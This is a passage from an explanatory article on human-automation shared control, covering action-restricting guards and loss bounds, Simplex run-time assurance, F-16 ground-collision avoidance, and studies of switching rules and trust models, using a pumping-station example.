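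Players had a free choice when *ε* was 1 and almost none when it was 0. They did best when it was around 0.1, beating people with a free choice by about 30% and the software alone by 2.3%. The software was much better than unaided people, and in such cases Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations usually do worse than the AI alone. One likely reason for the different result is that players didn't have to judge when to defer to the software, which had already removed the worst options.

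The gain over the software is small and probably slightly overstated, since the researchers picked the best tolerance from the same games they used to measure the gain. It also comes from one toy game with a short list of possible actions. The method can't yet handle a continuous range of settings, such as those on a pump dial.

Straitouri and colleagues say that their method ensures average performance at least as good as that of either party alone. This is plausible if they can find the best tolerance, because the options include 0 and 1. To help find it, the software adds a small random boost to the values, so average performance changes smoothly with *ε*. A search algorithm can then test a few tolerances and concentrate on the promising ranges. However, a good average doesn't limit how much one bad player can lose.

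### How small losses add up

Even if every permitted action is nearly as good as the best, an operator can lose a lot by repeatedly choosing slightly worse ones. The total loss depends on how much weight the designer gives to future rewards. A *discount factor* *β*, between 0 and 1, sets this weight by multiplying a reward by *β* for each step of delay.

Let *V*(*s*) be the highest total value anyone could achieve from situation *s*. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total if the operator takes action *a* now and every later action is the best available. The guard permits *a* only if

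*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≥ *V*(*s*) − *ε*

Now suppose the operator always makes the worst permitted choice, and let *L* be the largest total loss this can cause from any situation. The first choice loses at most *ε*. From the next step on, the operator can lose at most *L* again, but discounting reduces this to *βL*. Therefore

*L* ≤ *ε* + *βL*, which gives *L* ≤ *ε*/(1 − *β*)

The same result comes from adding the losses one at a time: *ε* + *βε* + *β*²*ε* + … = *ε*/(1 − *β*).

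Suppose the operator at the station makes one decision an hour, and the guard permits a loss of up to 0.05 units each time.

| Discount factor | Weight given to a loss 24 hours away | Largest total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.5 units |
| 0.99 | 79% | 5 units |
| 0.999 | 98% | 50 units |

To keep the total below 1 unit with a discount factor of 0.99, a designer must reduce the tolerance to 0.01 units.

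Without more information about the process, this bound can't be any tighter, because an operator who wastes exactly *ε* of electricity every hour, with no other effect, causes the full loss the bound allows. If one step can change the reward by at most *D*, no operator can lose more than *D*/(1 − *β*) even without a guard, so the guard's bound is useful only when *ε* is smaller than *D*.

The derivation assumes that the guard uses the true values. The guards in the video games use learned estimates of those values, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

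Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, limit the total loss instead of the loss at each step. They look for the largest sets of permitted actions that keep the result within a chosen percentage of the best possible, even if the user always picks the worst permitted action. This can allow more freedom than a fixed limit per step, because the user may not have the chance to lose *ε* every time.

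Giving the operator a choice at one step can limit the choices that can be allowed at another. Suppose the designer accepts a total loss of 5 units, and two successive decisions each have an alternative that adds a loss of 4. The guard can permit the alternative at either decision but not at both, so the designer has to decide where the operator's judgement is worth more.

Milani Fard and Pineau applied their method to data from a trial of depression treatments with more than 4,000 patients. For patients with the mildest symptoms at the second stage, a doctor who accepted no loss in the chance of remission had only one treatment option. Accepting a relative loss of 1.5% gave the doctor two options, and accepting 2% gave four. The doctor could then consider side effects or the patient's wishes, which the model did not include. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision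 Making*, pursue the same goal with an algorithm that learns sets of nearly equivalent actions without first building a model.

Milani Fard and Pineau also tested near-best sets on people, who had to find Wikipedia pages containing a target word by clicking on words. For some players, the computer highlighted the words its model rated highly. With three of the four target words they report, these players found significantly more pages than players without highlights. With the fourth, where the computer alone did worse than people, the highlights made no clear difference. Players could still click on any word, so the experiment tested the sets only as advice, not as limits enforced by a guard.

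### Limited adjustment and disuse

Many operators currently choose between full automatic control and full manual control. For those who dislike the automatic unit, permission to adjust it slightly is extra freedom, so restricting what they can command may not put them off using the automation.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested limits on how much people could change a model's forecasts. In the first of three studies, 288 people predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They learned that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own. A second group had the same choice, but could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles if they chose the model. A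 third could instead change any 10 of the model's 20 forecasts. A fourth saw all the model's forecasts and could use them as much as they liked.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust it, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. In the second study, the size of the permitted adjustment made surprisingly little difference. They conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome but didn't care much about the amount. In the third study, people with limited freedom were about as satisfied as those with unlimited freedom, and the limits led to better long-run performance once people had received feedback.

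People's adjustments often make a good model's forecasts worse, so allowing them helps only if enough more people use the model. In the study, the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Suppose that people's own forecasts are off by 22.5, and that 40% of people choose the model when they can't adjust it and 70% when they can. If adjustments add 1 percentile to the model's error, the average error across everyone falls from 20.5 to 19.7. If they add more than about 2.1, the average error rises instead. Because adjustments are limited to 10 percentiles, none can add more than that to the error on any student.

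At the pumping station, an operator who distrusts the automatic unit might leave the selector on AUTO if the panel allowed small changes to the target level. A slightly worse target would probably do much less harm than a whole night on HAND. If so, limiting operators to small changes would reduce both disuse and the harm from bad commands. This is a guess, because the evidence comes from forecasts, not a running process.

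The forecasters also knew the limit in advance and could refuse the model. The Lunar Lander guard instead changed players' commands during flight. Players generally found it helpful, especially for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the spacecraft. Reddy and colleagues warn that software that keeps ignoring people's commands can make those commands worse, because people rely on seeing the effects of what they do. Operators may therefore accept a limit more easily if they can see it before they act, like the faded tiles in the wildfire game, than if they discover it when the machine does something other than what they commanded.

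## Automatic takeover from the operator

A permitted set restricts the operator all the time, even when the process is far from danger. Another kind of guard leaves the operator free until the process nears a point of no return, and then takes control away. At the pumping station, the operator could turn the dial to any setting, but if the water reached 4.5 metres, the guard would switch the pump off until the level had fallen.

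Engineers call this approach *run-time assurance* because the guard checks for danger while the system runs, so nobody has to prove beforehand that whoever is in control will behave well.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is *Simplex*, by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It has a *primary* controller that performs well but cannot be proven safe, and a *backup* controller that performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A *monitor* acts as the guard, watching the process and switching from the primary to the backup when necessary. According to a thesis that Sha supervised (Crenshaw, 2008), the combined system keeps the safety of the backup and gains the features of the primary.

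Sha's main concern was complex software. His examples include the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight control software is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions that a simpler backup could handle. The backup's rules come from the Boeing 747, which had used them for more than 25 years.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify. After major surgery, for example, a patient may have a pump with a button that delivers more morphine, which can be lethal in large doses. No test can prove that a patient in pain will press the button sensibly, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it.

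For some tasks, a guard can check the finished result. Sha gives the example of a fast but unproven program that sorts a list. A short check tests whether the list is in order, and if the check fails or time runs out, a slow, proven program sorts it instead. The user always gets a correctly sorted list within a known time limit.

A guard on a physical process can predict where a command would take the process, but it usually can't determine whether the command is correct. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others without proof that they are correct.

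### The recoverable set

The guard has to take over from the operator before the process reaches its limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 mph. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The *recoverable set* consists of the states from which the backup can keep the process within its limits from then on, and the guard has to act before the process leaves that set.

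The switching example with controllers A and B can show how large this set is. Suppose A is the backup, and *x* and *y* must both stay between −1 and 1. A always reduces 10*x*² + *y*², so once this quantity is 1 or less, it stays that way while A is in control. The states that meet this condition form an ellipse that reaches 1 in the *y* direction but only 0.32 in the *x* direction.

If *y* is zero, the guard must therefore take over when *x* reaches 0.32, although the limit is 1. An error of 0.4 in *x* is within the limit, but a quarter turn of A's spiral would convert it to an error of about 1.2 in *y*, which is over the limit. The ellipse covers only a quarter of the states within the limits, so the guard would take control from the operator in the other three quarters. A backup that swung less would leave the operator much more freedom.

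According to a set of slides by Foo, Sha's 2001 paper on Simplex, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, used the same method. A computer searches for the largest ellipse (or its equivalent in more dimensions) that fits inside the limits, and the ellipse's edge becomes the switching line.

For complicated machines, this method can produce a set much smaller than the true one. The guard can instead simulate the backup from the current state, many times a second, and check that it would reach a condition known to be safe. A car could stop in a safe place, while an aeroplane, which can't stop in the air, might fly in a circle. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better in changing surroundings but depends on accurate forecasts, and forecasts tend to get less accurate the further ahead they extend.

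### How early to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The driver is the primary controller, and the backup is an automatic system that brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of half a second. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and then needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so the backup must take over at least 35 metres before the obstacle.

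The distance depends on several assumptions:

| Situation | Guard must act at |
|---|---|
| 20 m/s, dry road | 35 metres |
| 20 m/s, driver accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 39 metres |
| 20 m/s, wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s² | 60 metres |
| 30 m/s, dry road | 71 metres |

The second row matters because a bound has to hold for every operator, including one who presses the accelerator at the worst moment. The 35-metre figure assumes that the car keeps a steady speed until the brakes take effect.

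A designer might set the guard to act at 60 metres whenever the car is doing 20 m/s, in case the road is wet. But a driver on a dry road who starts braking at 45 metres, at a moderate 5 m/s², will stop 5 metres short of the obstacle without help. The 60-metre guard would already have taken over from this driver, while the 35-metre guard, which adjusts its distance as the car slows, would never have acted. If the designer chooses 35 metres and the road turns out to be wet, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. A sensor that measures how slippery the road is would reduce both problems.

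The same difficulty arises when a guard can't measure everything it needs. *Barrier Pairs for Safety Control of Uncertain Output Feedback Systems* (He and Tanaka, 2022) describes a guard that calculates the worst state consistent with its measurements and acts on that. This preserves the guarantee, but the guard will sometimes intervene when the true state is safe.

### Giving control back

A guard also needs a rule for returning control. Suppose the guard at the pumping station takes over at 4.5 metres and returns control as soon as the level is below 4.5. If the operator has left the dial at full, the pump restarts when the level falls slightly, and the guard stops it when the level rises again. The pump could switch on and off every few seconds.

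Two thresholds prevent rapid switching between the guard and the operator. The guard takes over when the level reaches 4.5 metres and returns control only when it falls to 4.0. If the level can't rise or fall faster than half a metre an hour, then after the first takeover each of them keeps control for at least an hour at a time. The gap between the thresholds has the same effect as a dwell time, but doesn't delay the guard in an emergency, because the guard always acts at 4.5 metres. A gap of 1 centimetre would guarantee only 72 seconds between switches.

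Hobbs and colleagues call a guard *latched* if the backup stays in control until a stated release condition holds, and *unlatched* if control returns as soon as the process is back in the safe set. An unlatched guard interferes less but is more likely to switch control back and forth. A designer can also make the guard adjust the operator's command by the smallest amount that keeps the process safe, instead of replacing it. This avoids sudden changes but, like the Lunar Lander guard, is closer to shared control.

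### What the guard guarantees

If the process starts in the recoverable set and the guard works as designed, the process stays within its limits whatever the operator does. The proof doesn't depend on the operator or the primary controller, so it remains valid after a change of operator or controller software.

The 4.5-metre guard would stop an overflow whether a person or the automatic unit caused it, which limits the damage from a missed takeover. But the guard must have its own way to measure the level. If it used the stuck float, it would register 2.8 metres and never act.

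The guarantee covers safety but not efficiency. An operator could hold the tank at 4.4 metres all night, or let the level swing up and down, without triggering the guard. Suppose a second guard keeps the level from falling too low, and the worst manual operation within these limits loses 5 units a night. An operator can then lose the town at most 5 units a night, compared with 102 or more for a night with a flood. However, the guard doesn't reduce the 2 units lost in an ordinary needless takeover.

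Leaving the backup in control all the time would also be safe, but it would usually keep the machine from doing its job. He and Tanaka give the example of a robot that helps a person move. If its safety controller ran permanently, the robot wouldn't help.

### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. It has been in service on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. A pilot may black out in a tight turn, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of them.

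Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the design requirements in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control or exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, fight other aircraft and fly in close formation without interruption.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing collisions is the collision avoidance system's lowest priority because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

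Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its satellite position and altitude, and compares the path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control. It waits until the last instant for the same reason that the car's guard should wait until 35 metres. The pilot can override the system, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of its developers. The system therefore can't guarantee safety against every possible pilot, although an unconscious pilot can't override it.

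AFRL credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the difference may only reflect when each was last updated. It is hard to know what would have happened without the system in every case, but a pilot who is unconscious in a steep dive has very little chance of recovering in time. The counts don't include how often the system pulled up needlessly, which would show how well it meets its second priority.

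In testing that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. That record can't rule out a failure rate as high as about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. But a failed recovery leaves the pilot no worse off than having no system, so a backup like this can be worthwhile without being nearly perfect. An unnecessary recovery could do new harm, which is a good reason to put "do no harm" first.

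The system took a long time to reach pilots. It was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out hours flown. When he included them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots were incapacitated or reacted too slowly, rather than because of combat or mechanical faults.

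Some F-16s still don't have Auto-GCAS. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that Taiwan lost an F-16 without the system in January 2026, after the pilot said that a computer fault prevented him from seeing his altitude. The older jets' analogue flight controls make installation difficult, and Taiwan may not finish the work until 2028. The US Navy is about to begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

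### Envelope protection in airliners

Many airliners have a different guard, *flight-envelope protection*. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and forces within which the aircraft can fly safely. Envelope protection leaves the pilot flying but limits how far the controls can push the aircraft, whereas Auto GCAS takes over completely for a few seconds. This makes envelope protection closer to a permitted set that restricts the pilot only near the edge of the envelope.

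Manufacturers disagree about how firm the limits should be. In an Airbus under normal law, the pilot can't exceed certain limits however hard they pull the stick. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near the limits, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed them. Only the Airbus approach can provide a bound that holds for every pilot, but Boeing's lets a pilot who has a good reason go beyond the limits.

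Envelope protection and Auto GCAS also guard against different dangers. Envelope protection can stop a pilot from stalling, but an aircraft can still fly into a mountain at a safe speed and angle.

Both systems need reliable data. Air France Flight 447 lost its stall protection when its airspeed readings became unreliable. Removing the protection was defensible, since protection that acts on false data can itself cause a crash, but the pilots lost it when they badly needed it.

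### Three ways to combine a driver and an automatic system

Automatic takeover is one way to combine a person and a machine, and few experiments have compared it with others. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) reports one such comparison, made at the University of Michigan. Eleven people steered a simulated vehicle around obstacles at a constant 10 m/s. Obstacles appeared 40 metres ahead, so drivers had about four seconds to react.

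The experiment tested three arrangements:

- **Autopilot.** The automation steered, and the driver could take over by pressing a button.
- **Active safety.** The driver steered, and the automation took over if it expected a collision.
- **Haptic shared control.** Both turned the wheel at the same time, and the driver could overpower the automation by gripping harder.

Each run had ten obstacles. Two were invisible to the driver (a "human fault") and two were invisible to the automation (an "automation fault"). Drivers knew this, but not which obstacles would be affected. Each driver completed three runs with each arrangement.

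| Obstacles hit | No fault | Human fault | Automation fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Active safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |
| Driver alone | 0 of 264 | 66 of 66 | | 66 of 330 (20%) |

All three arrangements did much better than a driver alone, who had no way to avoid an invisible obstacle. Overall, the differences among the three were not statistically significant. The only clear difference was under human faults, where active safety led to far more collisions than the other two.

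This is a poor result for automatic takeover, which should correct human faults. It happened mostly because the automation steered by turning the wheel with a motor while the driver was still holding it. Bhardwaj and colleagues observed that drivers often wouldn't let go, and so steered into obstacles they couldn't see. Automatic takeover isn't guaranteed to work if the operator can overpower it. The researchers note that the result could be very different in a car that steers electronically, where the automation can turn the wheels without moving the steering wheel, although returning control might then take longer.

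Autopilot had its own weakness that doesn't appear in the collision counts. When the automation missed an obstacle, drivers who avoided it swerved later under autopilot, starting 8.3 metres before the obstacle on average, compared with 11.0 metres under active safety. They also swerved more widely. Drivers using active safety were already steering, so they didn't have to take over first.

Adding a second party also caused some new collisions. Across the three arrangements, drivers hit 9 of the 594 obstacles that both parties could detect. At that rate, people driving alone would have hit about four of the 264 obstacles they could see, but they hit none. This fits the evidence that transferring control is itself harmful, though haptic shared control, which has no sudden transfers, also led to one such collision.

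The faults were much more common than in real driving, and drivers expected them. If a car's automation failed once a year, drivers would be less alert, which would probably hurt autopilot most. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how the arrangements handle a fault than about how many collisions each would cause on the road.

### When the operator doesn't respond

An operator can do nothing, rather than the wrong thing, because they are asleep, ill or absent. The guard should then try to get a response before taking over, since a takeover is unnecessary if the operator is about to respond.

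An Auto GCAS rescue in May 2016 shows how quickly warnings can give way to automatic takeover. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000, which at that rate of descent was only about three seconds later. His instructor shouted over the radio three times. When the student still didn't respond, the system rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

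There is far more time at the pumping station. A bell could ring at 4.0 metres and the panel could telephone the manager at 4.25, before the guard stops the pump at 4.5. If the level rises half a metre an hour, somebody has an hour after the bell to respond.

If the driver doesn't respond to a self-driving car's request to take over, the car should stay in control, because switching off would leave nobody driving. It can repeat the request with louder sounds, flashing lights or a tug on the seat belt, and finally stop. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires this stop. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the first request before it begins to stop.

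While the automation waits for the operator to respond, the system must stay in the recoverable set, the states from which the automation can still bring it to safety. In a ten-second wait, a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 300 metres, and it needs about another 113 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The automation must therefore be able to drive safely for more than 400 metres after it alerts the driver. This is realistic if it can detect the end of the road markings well ahead, but not if its main sensor has just failed. A car that may lose its main sensor needs a backup that can stop it without that sensor.

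A longer wait gives slow drivers more time and avoids needless stops, but it requires more of the automation. In the takeover experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took 19.8 seconds on average to take over, so a car that stopped after ten seconds would have stopped for many people who were able to drive. They might have responded faster if they had known they had only ten seconds.

Stopping isn't always safe, because a stationary car in a motorway lane can cause a collision. A better backup would move the car to the hard shoulder before stopping. That requires automation that can change lanes, which is harder to verify than automation that only brakes.

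The rule for returning control should also be stricter when the operator hasn't responded. At the pumping station, a falling water level shows that the tank is safe, but not that the operator is awake. The guard should keep control until the operator deliberately accepts it, such as by pressing a key. Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft is on a safe path, whether or not the pilot has recovered. In the 2016 rescue, the student regained consciousness during the climb and pulled the nose up further. If he had stayed unconscious, the system would presumably have had to rescue him again the next time the aircraft began to dive.

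## Switching rules that model the operator

A guard that has to work for every operator must allow for one who does the worst possible thing at the worst moment. If a designer knows roughly how operators behave, a less cautious rule may do better on average.

Suppose the manager of the pumping station is deciding whether to let operators override the automatic unit. Automation alone costs 1.02 units a night. With overrides allowed, the cost is 0.40 units under a watchful operator and 1.09 under a careless one. If nine in ten operators are watchful, allowing overrides costs about 0.47 units a night on average, less than half as much as forbidding them.

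That figure guarantees much less than a bound. It depends on the manager's estimate of who works there, and an operator who doesn't fit the estimate, such as one who sets the pump to full and goes home, can still cause a flood. Even a correct estimate describes an average, so some nights can still be very bad. The estimate also has to stay correct once the rule is in use, but the rule may change how operators behave.

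### A rule based on the cost of switching

*Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) treats the human and the automation as a team with a single total cost to minimise. One of them is in control at each step, and either can request a transfer. Each request carries a penalty, *h* for the human (attention and the effort of reorienting) and *a* for the automation.

When the human is in control, control passes to the automation only if both request the switch. When the automation is in control, control always passes to the human if both request it. If only the human requests it, the override succeeds with probability *p*, because the interface may be slow or the system may not release control.

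Suppose the automation is in control, and let *D* be the amount by which future costs would fall if the human had control instead. The team has three sensible options:

| Option | Change in expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the automation in control | 0 |
| The human overrides alone | *h* − *pD* |
| Both agree to a handover | *h* + *a* − *D* |

Overriding alone is better than doing nothing if *D* is above *h*/*p*, and better than an agreed handover if *D* is below *a*/(1 − *p*). Both can be true only if *h*/*p* is no larger than *a*/(1 − *p*), which rearranges to

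*p* ≥ *h*/(*h* + *a*)

If *h* is 3 and *a* is 1, the threshold is 0.75. With a *p* of 0.9, overriding alone is the best option when *D* is between 3.3 and 10. With a *p* of 0.6, *D* would have to be above 5 and below 2.5 at once, so overriding alone is never best.

An unreliable override can still be useful, because the threshold only compares overriding with an agreed handover. An agreed handover is possible only if the automation can detect that it should give up control. When the float sticks at the pumping station, the unit detects no fault, so it can't start a handover. Overriding is then worthwhile whenever *D* is above *h*/*p*, however low *p* is.

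The published rule also seems to contain a mistake. When *p* is below the threshold, the only options left are doing nothing and an agreed handover, and the handover is better once *D* exceeds *h* + *a*. Banik and Hovakimyan never compare these two options directly in their proof. Their rule uses *h*/*p* and *a*/(1 − *p*) instead, so it can select the worse one.

### The simulated results

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated vehicle that had to stay in the centre of a straight lane for three seconds. They simulated the human with a fixed formula that corrected errors more sharply than the automation did.

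| Who steers | Worst-case cost | Reduction from automation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Automation alone | 270.2 | |
| Human alone | 222.5 | 17.64% |
| Switching every ten steps | 230.2 | 14.8% |
| Flip-Team, with the automation starting | 219.8 | 18.65% |

Nearly all of the 18.65% comes from putting the simulated human in charge. Compared with the better of the two parties alone, Flip-Team reduces the cost by only 1.2%. "Worst case" here means the vehicle's worst starting position, not the operator's worst behaviour, so the result doesn't bound the cost across operator behaviour, which is what matters for switched control. The simulation, which involved no human participants, also set *p* to 0.6, below the threshold of two-thirds, so it never tested the situation in which overriding alone is beneficial.

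*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a companion paper by the same two researchers, applies the rule to a simulated drone descending to a target height. The rule's average cost was 40.5, which is 6% lower than the human alone (43.2) and 11% lower than the automation alone (45.6). (The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which doesn't match its table.) A switching rule that sounds reasonable can also be worse than never switching. A simpler rule, which gave the human control whenever the drone was far from its target, had a cost of 55.3.

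### Willingness is not judgement

In the drone paper, *p* is the likelihood that the operator will choose to override. Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating it from past behaviour as the share of moments at which the operator stepped in, out of all the moments when the automation was in control and had not issued a handover request.

The takeover rate measures how willing operators are to intervene, but not whether they choose the right moments. The watchful operator at the pumping station takes over on about 11% of nights and the careless one on about 20%, because the careless one makes twice as many needless takeovers. By this measure the careless operator looks more engaged, and an operator who switched to HAND every night would score 100%.

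Flip-Team has no variable for judgement because it assumes both parties know *D* and act on it. In practice, the operator often has to work out whether the automation is failing, which is the hardest part of the job.

The drone paper suggests alerting operators whose estimated *p* is too low. If the automation gets better at requesting handovers, these alerts could encourage needless takeovers. The estimate excludes moments when the automation requested a handover, so the remaining moments would mostly be ones when a sensible operator does nothing. The estimated *p* would therefore fall even if the operator were just as attentive. Banik and Hovakimyan leave modeling how *p* changes with experience to future work.

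### Switching according to trust

Other rules estimate how much the operator trusts the automation. In many designs, the person takes over from a robot after losing trust in it, but Wang, Humphrey and colleagues (2017) propose the opposite in *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop*.

In one scheme, one person supervises several robots that must visit a list of places. Each robot's automatic planner divides the map into squares and avoids every square that contains any part of an obstacle. This is safe but can lead to long detours. A person looking through the robot's camera might see a gap and plan a shorter, riskier route through it. The software therefore suggests manual planning for the robot whose estimated trust has risen most, if the rise is large enough. The person picks only the points along the route, and the robot still drives itself between them.

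The software estimates the person's trust in the robot from the robot's and the person's performance, any faults, the person's interventions and their occasional reports of trust. A wrong estimate can waste time but shouldn't cause a crash, because a monitor based partly on Simplex returns planning to the automatic planner if the robot gets too close to an obstacle. This seems a sensible way to use an uncertain model of a person.

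But the trust estimate can reinforce itself. Wang and colleagues give more destinations to robots with higher estimated trust, and score each robot partly by its share of the destinations reached so far. If two equally good robots start with six and three destinations, the first will eventually score twice as high on this measure, which raises its estimated trust further. Operators could also learn that reporting more trust brings more requests to plan routes, and stop reporting it when they are busy.

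### Three patterns of trust

A trust-based rule also has to allow for differences between people. Lee and Moray's equation from the pasteurisation plant weights rises and falls in performance equally. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, let the two weights differ.

Their 51 participants supervised a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors. They set how far the swarm spread out, which made the search faster but detection less certain. They also did subtractions and reported changes in their trust. For each person, Williams and colleagues fitted an equation of the form

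*T*<sub>t+1</sub> = *A T*<sub>t</sub> + *B P*<sub>t</sub> + *G*

*T* is trust, and *P* is the recent rate of finding survivors minus the average rate so far. The constants *A*, *B* and *G* have one set of values when the swarm is doing better than its average and another when it is doing worse. Williams and colleagues then sorted people into three groups by their values of *A*.

| Group | Share of people | Pattern |
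|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | Trust rises and falls at similar speeds |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | Quick to lose trust, slow to regain it |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | Quick to gain trust, slow to lose it |

These groups are tentative. The optimistic pattern probably rests on four people, since the percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, though these add up to 49 rather than 51. Williams and colleagues chose three groups because more would have left some people alone in a group. The equation for the pessimistic group also has a negative *B*, which would implausibly mean that finding survivors faster than usual directly lowers trust.

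For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the shared equation had a smaller maximum error in people's second session than equations fitted to each person. Williams and colleagues attribute this to people responding differently in the two sessions. If so, a model of an individual operator can be out of date by the next session, even if the rules stay the same.

The study provides no direct evidence about takeovers, because participants adjusted the swarm without taking control of it. Williams and colleagues hope future systems will estimate trust as they run and adjust their behaviour to guide it to an appropriate level. This might make the estimate less informative. If a swarm searched the easiest areas first to build trust, high trust would be weak evidence that it could cope with the difficult ones. A switching rule needs information about what the automation can do as well as how much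 the operator trusts it.

### When either party can switch

In a *mixed-initiative* system, either the operator or the software can start a transfer of control. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a system built for a rescue robot. The operator can drive the robot with a joypad, or click on a map and let it drive itself.

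The software compares the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed an ideal planner would choose if there were no unexpected obstacles. To ignore brief hesitations, it smooths the shortfall *e*:

*E*<sub>t</sub> = 0.06 *e*<sub>t</sub> + 0.94 *E*<sub>t−1</sub>

Chiou and colleagues first made the software switch when *E* passed 0.07 metres per second. If the robot stops completely, its shortfall is 0.1 metres per second, and *E* passes the threshold after about 20 updates. They chose the values 0.06 and 0.07 because these best reproduced when operators in an earlier study had decided to switch, so the software roughly models operators' own judgement.

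This version switched far too often in a pilot test. Chiou and colleagues replaced the sharp threshold with graded categories of error. They also stopped the software from intervening while the robot was reversing, since whoever is driving is probably trying to get out of trouble. They tested the new version first in a simulated maze and then with a real robot that searched offices for stuffed animals standing in for victims. Both experiments gave operators a second task to distract them.

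| Average time to finish | Simulated robot (16 people) | Real robot (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator drives throughout | | 366 seconds |
| Only the operator can switch | 419 seconds | 328 seconds |
| Only the software can switch | 392 seconds | |
| Either can switch | 374 seconds | 350 seconds |

In the simulation, people finished fastest when either they or the software could switch, and they reported less workload than when only they could. But the times for operator-only switching came from the same people seven months earlier, so practice could explain much of the improvement. When both could switch, the software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and it started none for four of the 16 people.

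Chiou and colleagues dealt with this problem in the real-robot experiment by having every participant use all three arrangements, in varying order. Letting the operator switch was clearly better than joypad driving alone. Letting the software switch as well brought no further gain. The average time was 22 seconds longer, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Chiou and colleagues blame conflicts between the operator and the software over who has control. Their software is designed on the assumption that whoever is driving will follow the planner's route fairly closely. An operator who leaves the route for a good reason can look like one who is failing, so the software takes control and the operator takes it back. Consistent with this explanation, operators made about 11.7 switches per run themselves when the software could also switch, compared with 9.1 when it couldn't. Runs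 in which the software switched more often also took longer, although a difficult run would give it more reasons to switch anyway.

A dwell time would slow such a contest, but it could also leave the wrong party in control. Letting the operator always override the software would end the contest, but the software then couldn't correct an operator who was wrong.

Participants in the simulation may also have adapted by watching the robot less closely than the earlier operators whose switching the software had learned from. Most said they trusted the software to take over if necessary, and one said the robot would do something meaningful even if completely neglected.

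It can be reasonable for operators to watch less as the failures that only they can find become rarer. But a designer who assumes they will keep checking as often as before will underestimate how long those failures go unnoticed.

### Learning which party to use

Software can learn from results whether the operator or the automation does better in given conditions, without starting from a model of the operator. Researchers often judge such software by its *regret*, the extra loss it builds up compared with the best rule in hindsight.

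At the pumping station, the automatic unit holds the water level on 62% of frosty nights, and an operator holds it on 75%. Suppose a program chooses the mode without having these figures. It tries each mode on an equal number of frosty nights, then keeps the one that did better. Each of those nights on AUTO adds an average of 0.13 failures compared with a night under the operator.

| Trial nights in each mode | Extra failures during the trial | Chance of keeping the wrong mode | Expected regret after 1,000 frosty nights |
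|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 | 19% | 26 failures |
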